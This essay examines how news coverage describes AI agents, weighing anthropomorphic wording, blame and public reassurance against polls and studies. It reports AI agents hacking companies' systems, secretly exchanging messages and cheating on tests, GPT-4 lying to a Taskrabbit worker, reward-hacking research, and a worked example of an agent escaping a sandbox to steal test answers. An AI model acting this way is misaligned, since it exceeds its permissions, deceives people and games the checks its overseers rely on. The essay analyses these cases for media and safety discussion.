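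Desai bases his argument about responsibility on the same mechanism that Russell uses to warn about AI, in which an AI pursues a fixed objective. He links to the textbook that Russell co-wrote for this idea. He calls the mechanism the "WarGames" problem, after the 1983 film in which an AI plays a game that threatens to set off a nuclear war. If developers do not specify what software may do, he writes, they should not be surprised when it "pursues all possible options to achieve its goal". He objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests that the companies could have done little about their agents.

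Readers of Mapping Ignorance would hardly be reassured, since Desai reports that Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies' systems and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments. If anything, he overstates the prediction, because agents in the office tasks usually did not take the forbidden shortcut.

Bender and Inie propose replacing "goal" with "success condition", "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", and "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT". They warn that even saying ChatGPT "struggles" describes it as if it had emotional states.

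"Success condition" has the advantage of describing what counts as finishing without suggesting that anybody longs to finish. But a reader who learns that a program's success condition was a passing score still can't tell whether the program stops after one attempt or tries a hundred different methods. Bender and Inie's rule of assigning agency to people has a similar weakness. "The students used ChatGPT" is accurate because the students decided to use it. "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face" holds the right company responsible, but it suggests that OpenAI's staff chose the target, when the agents did.

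*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* criticises media coverage by comparing chatbots with cars. When a car's brakes fail, reporters investigate the manufacturer's engineering and safety testing, and they don't write headlines in which the car apologises for the crash. The comparison is useful for deciding who should pay for the damage, but it fits the 2026 incidents poorly, because failed brakes have stopped working, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they worked so well.

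One version of the responsibility argument does turn into the reassurance. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American privacy group EPIC, that generative AI cannot feel, understand or intend anything. They want the law to treat chatbots as products and to make developers liable for the harm chatbots cause. They prefer "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" to "The chatbot changed its mind". All of this concerns present harms, such as chatbots that encourage delusions. But they also describe the risks of more advanced AI as hypothetical harms that could arise if "sentient, autonomous AI" were developed. This makes future danger depend on sentience, the assumption Russell attacks. The article was published in January 2026, and within months agents had attacked several companies, though nobody had shown that the agents were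 sentient.

### Treating the fear as a mistake

Philip Ball and Leif Weatherby criticise the fear itself. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball responds to the alarm that followed when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%, which Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". Ball is dismayed that so few journalists examined where these claims came from. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate for years, partly by cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. In his view, calling AI extraordinarily dangerous is another way of calling its makers geniuses. He writes that the real counter-argument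 concerns this framing, not the probabilities.

Journalists should ask who is making a claim and what that person stands to gain, but the answer doesn't settle whether the claim is true. AI companies could also gain from persuading people that their products are harmless. Ball's history of the idea includes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, so the industry did not impose the story alone. Although Ball rejects the industry's story, he has called for urgent legislation against AI's present dangers.

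In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, a New York Times opinion article, Weatherby (2026) accepts that many humanlike descriptions are harmless. He says that his dog loves him, though he doesn't think of that love in human terms, and he addresses a chatbot as "you" without believing that it is alive. He objects to the language of AI researchers, which he blames for the current "fear and panic" about out-of-control AI. His example is Anthropic researchers' comparison of a model to Edmund in *King Lear*, who is branded as base and decides to become more evil to match. The researchers believed that a model that learns to cheat in one area comes to see itself as a wrongdoer, and then behaves that way more broadly.

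The comparison with Edmund may well mislead people, but the researchers' claim about training does not depend on it. They claim that rewarding a model for cheating on one kind of task makes it misbehave on others. Other researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one for cheating, and counting how often each misbehaves on other tasks. A large difference would be just as worrying in a computer program without a soul. Weatherby writes that models keep doing things, possibly thousands of them, that might count as crimes in other circumstances. He wants people to choose their words better partly so that they can regulate AI rationally.

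### The captcha story

Critics of the coverage are sometimes right that it gives a model too much credit. In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, on the American talk show *Morning Joe*. In his telling, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve captchas, the distorted letters and numbers that websites use to keep out robots. It couldn't, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha. One of the hosts called the example terrifying. Harari also told the story in a newspaper article and on *The Daily Show*, where the audience gasped.

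Amanda Gefter, writing in Quanta Magazine, calls this story "wildly misleading", based on transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers ran the experiment. In Harari's version, people set the puzzle and GPT-4 does everything else, from thinking of hiring somebody to making up the excuse. The transcripts show that the model took less initiative, because the researchers contributed more than he describes.

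Who came up with the idea of hiring a person to solve the puzzle matters for predicting what a model will do without help. If researchers steered the model towards that solution, the episode is much weaker evidence that it would find a way round an obstacle alone. The lie is a separate issue, because a model can deceive a worker even in a situation that other people have arranged.

Harari could have avoided the problem by telling his audience who did what, without taking any position on what GPT-4 wanted. Checking who did what in the Hugging Face attack gives a different result. According to Cotra's account in Techdirt, the agents themselves found the way to exchange messages and worked out a general method of cheating on their tests. One exaggerated anecdote is therefore a good reason to ask for the records of other incidents, but not to assume that those are exaggerated too.

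### How often news stories humanise AI

Researchers who count humanlike language in the news get very different results depending on what they count. Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, interviewed Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune about a study they did with Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith. The team searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries, for places where "AI" or "ChatGPT" appears with a mental verb, such as "needs", "learns", "means", "understands" or "knows". They had assumed that such pairings would be widespread, but found that they were not common.

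Even the pairings the researchers found did not always treat AI as a person. In "AI needs a lot of electricity," the verb has the same sense as in "the lawn needs water." Mackiewicz concludes that strict lists of permitted and forbidden words are flawed because meaning depends on context. She would rather writers consider who their readers are and how they could interpret a word.

On the other hand, *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) reports that 88% of news articles contain some form of anthropomorphic description of AI. So do 74% of the abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. This sounds like a contradiction, but one study looked at how often certain words occur together, while the other counted every article with at least one humanlike description of any kind. Suppose that each sentence about AI had a 5% chance of containing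 such a description, independently of the others. An article with 40 of these sentences would then contain at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

Humanlike language could therefore be rare in individual sentences and still turn up in nearly every article.

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) distinguish between presenting a model as acting and presenting it as having a mind. From 18,032 articles about AI that 15 news outlets published between 2022 and 2024, they selected 1,631 that were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5% present the technology as acting, but only 8.8% do so in explicitly mental terms. So about four in five of the articles that present models as acting do not use explicitly mental terms. The study found no articles that attribute feelings or experiences to language models.

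Negations that denied a language model agency were also uncommon, appearing in only 6.19% (about 135) of the 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. Some journalists used humanlike language to attack chatbots, for example by calling them "bullshitters", so it did not always serve the companies' interests.

These articles all predate the break-ins of 2026, so the figures may understate how often reporters now write about what agents want or intend. The Associated Press told writers not to say that AI feels, but the figures suggest that this was fairly rare. Journalists far more commonly describe software as doing something, which is often accurate.

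### What readers believe about AI and its feelings

Many readers may not need to hear that chatbots feel nothing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), a review of the research, reports that people are generally sceptical that current systems are sentient, though they may ascribe a minimal degree of sentience to them. In one experiment, participants played an economic game in which they could earn more money by "harming" an AI. The AI described its suffering at length and begged them to stop if they did, and expressed gratitude or relief in equal detail if they did not. Participants tended to regard these displays as pretence, and the AI's claims had only a limited effect on whether they believed it was sentient.

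If most readers already believe that AI has no feelings, a journalist who says so tells them little new. Any reassurance would have to come from the further conclusion that something without feelings will not act against people.

Americans do not seem to have taken that step in large numbers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25% said they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Most people can hold both beliefs at once. For instance, if 80% of the same adults thought that AI feels nothing, then at least 53% would have to combine that belief with concern about survival:

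80% + 73% − 100% = 53%

The 80% figure is invented, and some concerned people may be imagining a future system that has feelings. In the same poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. People who mainly fear misuse have little reason to worry less when told that AI does not want anything.

### How descriptions affect trust and blame

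There is some experimental evidence about wording, but it concerns trust. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems in either humanlike or neutral language, chosen at random. Overall, the humanlike descriptions did not make participants more likely to trust the systems. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and kind of humanlike language. This weakens the general claim that such language makes the public trust AI too much. It doesn't show how language affects fear, because someone can trust a program to plan a holiday and still worry about what a more powerful one might do.

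Blame matters more to the responsibility argument. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a story in which a user and an AI both contribute to a theft from bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking. In the third, the AI works out that money would increase its influence in society and chooses both the goal and the method. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100:

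| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the method, but hardly at all when it chose the goal as well. Philosophers such as Shea think it matters a great deal whether a purpose comes from outside the system, but participants blamed the AI almost equally for hacking whether it was making money for its user or to gain influence.

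Participants still treated AI and people differently. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a human carrying them out, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same action. In another version, the researchers described the AI as a language model joined to a component that acts, and participants saw the acting component as the greater cause.

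Critics of the word "rogue" fear that blaming the AI protects the company. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated it a major cause of the theft, even though it was less directly involved. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but not for the AI. So people can hold a developer responsible without first concluding that the AI did nothing, and a reporter can describe an AI's choices while naming the company behind it. But Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided, not how its decisions were worded, and they told participants explicitly what each party did, so a headline that mentions only a "rogue AI" might still lead readers to forget the developer.

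### An experiment that seems to be missing

There appears to be no published experiment on whether telling people that AI does not want anything makes them less worried about a catastrophe, so the claim that the denial reassures the public is an inference. It is plausible, since writers such as Pagel have drawn the reassuring conclusion themselves, but a few writers may not be typical of readers. The denial could also have no effect, or it could leave people just as worried and angrier with the companies.

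Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving all readers the same account of a break-in by an AI agent and adding, for a randomly chosen half, a sentence saying that AI does not want anything. They could then ask what the agent would do if engineers closed the gap it had used. If readers who saw the extra sentence were more likely to answer that the agent would give up, the sentence would have misled them about the agent's behaviour. Asking only how worried readers are would not be enough, because some might worry less for a good reason, such as no longer expecting AI to hate them.

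### Six ways to describe the same incident

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a sandbox, and the test turns out to be impossible to pass by the permitted method. The agent finds a gap in the sandbox, breaks into another company's server and takes the answers. A journalist could describe this in any of the following ways, each partly right.

| Wording | What it gets right | What a reader may wrongly conclude | Wording that keeps the prediction |
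|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI wanted to escape." | The agent got out, and nobody had told it to. | It disliked being inside and would try to leave even if it had no task. | "The agent left the sandbox to get the answers. Nothing suggests that it minded being inside, but it may look for another way out if it still needs them." |
| "The agent went rogue." | The agent did something its developers had not intended. | It turned against its developers, who could have done nothing about it. | "The agent bore nobody a grudge. It used a gap that the company had left open, and it may find others." |
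| "It is only code." | The agent is software, and there is no agreed evidence that it feels anything. | It can do only what a programmer planned, and it stops when its first method fails. | "It is software with no known feelings, but when one method fails it may try others, including some that nobody planned." |
| "It only did what people told it to do." | People set the task. | People also chose the method, so clear orders are all that is needed. | "People chose the task, and the agent chose the method. Even without desires of its own, it could choose another harmful one." |
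| "The company's software broke into a server." | The company is answerable for what its software does. | Staff ordered the break-in, or one repair will prevent the next. | "The company's software broke into a server to pass a test. It felt no malice as far as anyone knows, but it may try another route if engineers close this one." |
| "It kept trying other ways to finish the task." | The agent changed its method but not its target. | It was as determined as a person would be, or it will never give up. | "It kept trying other ways to finish the task, without any sign that it felt frustrated, and it may do so again." |

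A good wording leaves readers expecting the agent to keep trying when something blocks it. "It is only code" does worst. It is true, but a reader who thinks of a pocket calculator will expect the agent to display an error and stop. "It only did what people told it to do" is nearly as bad, because it suggests that the agent's next method will be one that somebody asked for. The sentence about the company's software puts the blame in the right place, but readers still have to guess what the software will do next.

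"The AI wanted to escape" is better than either, since a reader would at least expect another attempt. But it can mislead the reader about when the attempts will end. If engineers put the answers inside the sandbox, an agent that left only to get them has no further reason to leave, whereas one that hated confinement would still try to get out. "The agent went rogue" can also mislead, because a reader may expect the agent to keep attacking people after the test is over.

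The sentence "It kept trying other ways to finish the task" is acceptable as written. The longer version adds only the denial of feeling and the word "may". The "may" matters because models differ in how readily they take forbidden shortcuts. A reporter who knows how often a particular model breaks a rule when blocked should give that figure, because it will help readers more than any choice of verb.

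Most of these alternatives are too long for a headline, and Bender and Inie admit that their own replacements can also be longer and a little clunky. But a headline writer could avoid mentioning feelings with something as short as "Company's AI agents hacked a rival to pass a test," and readers could still guess what the agents might do if their first attempt failed.
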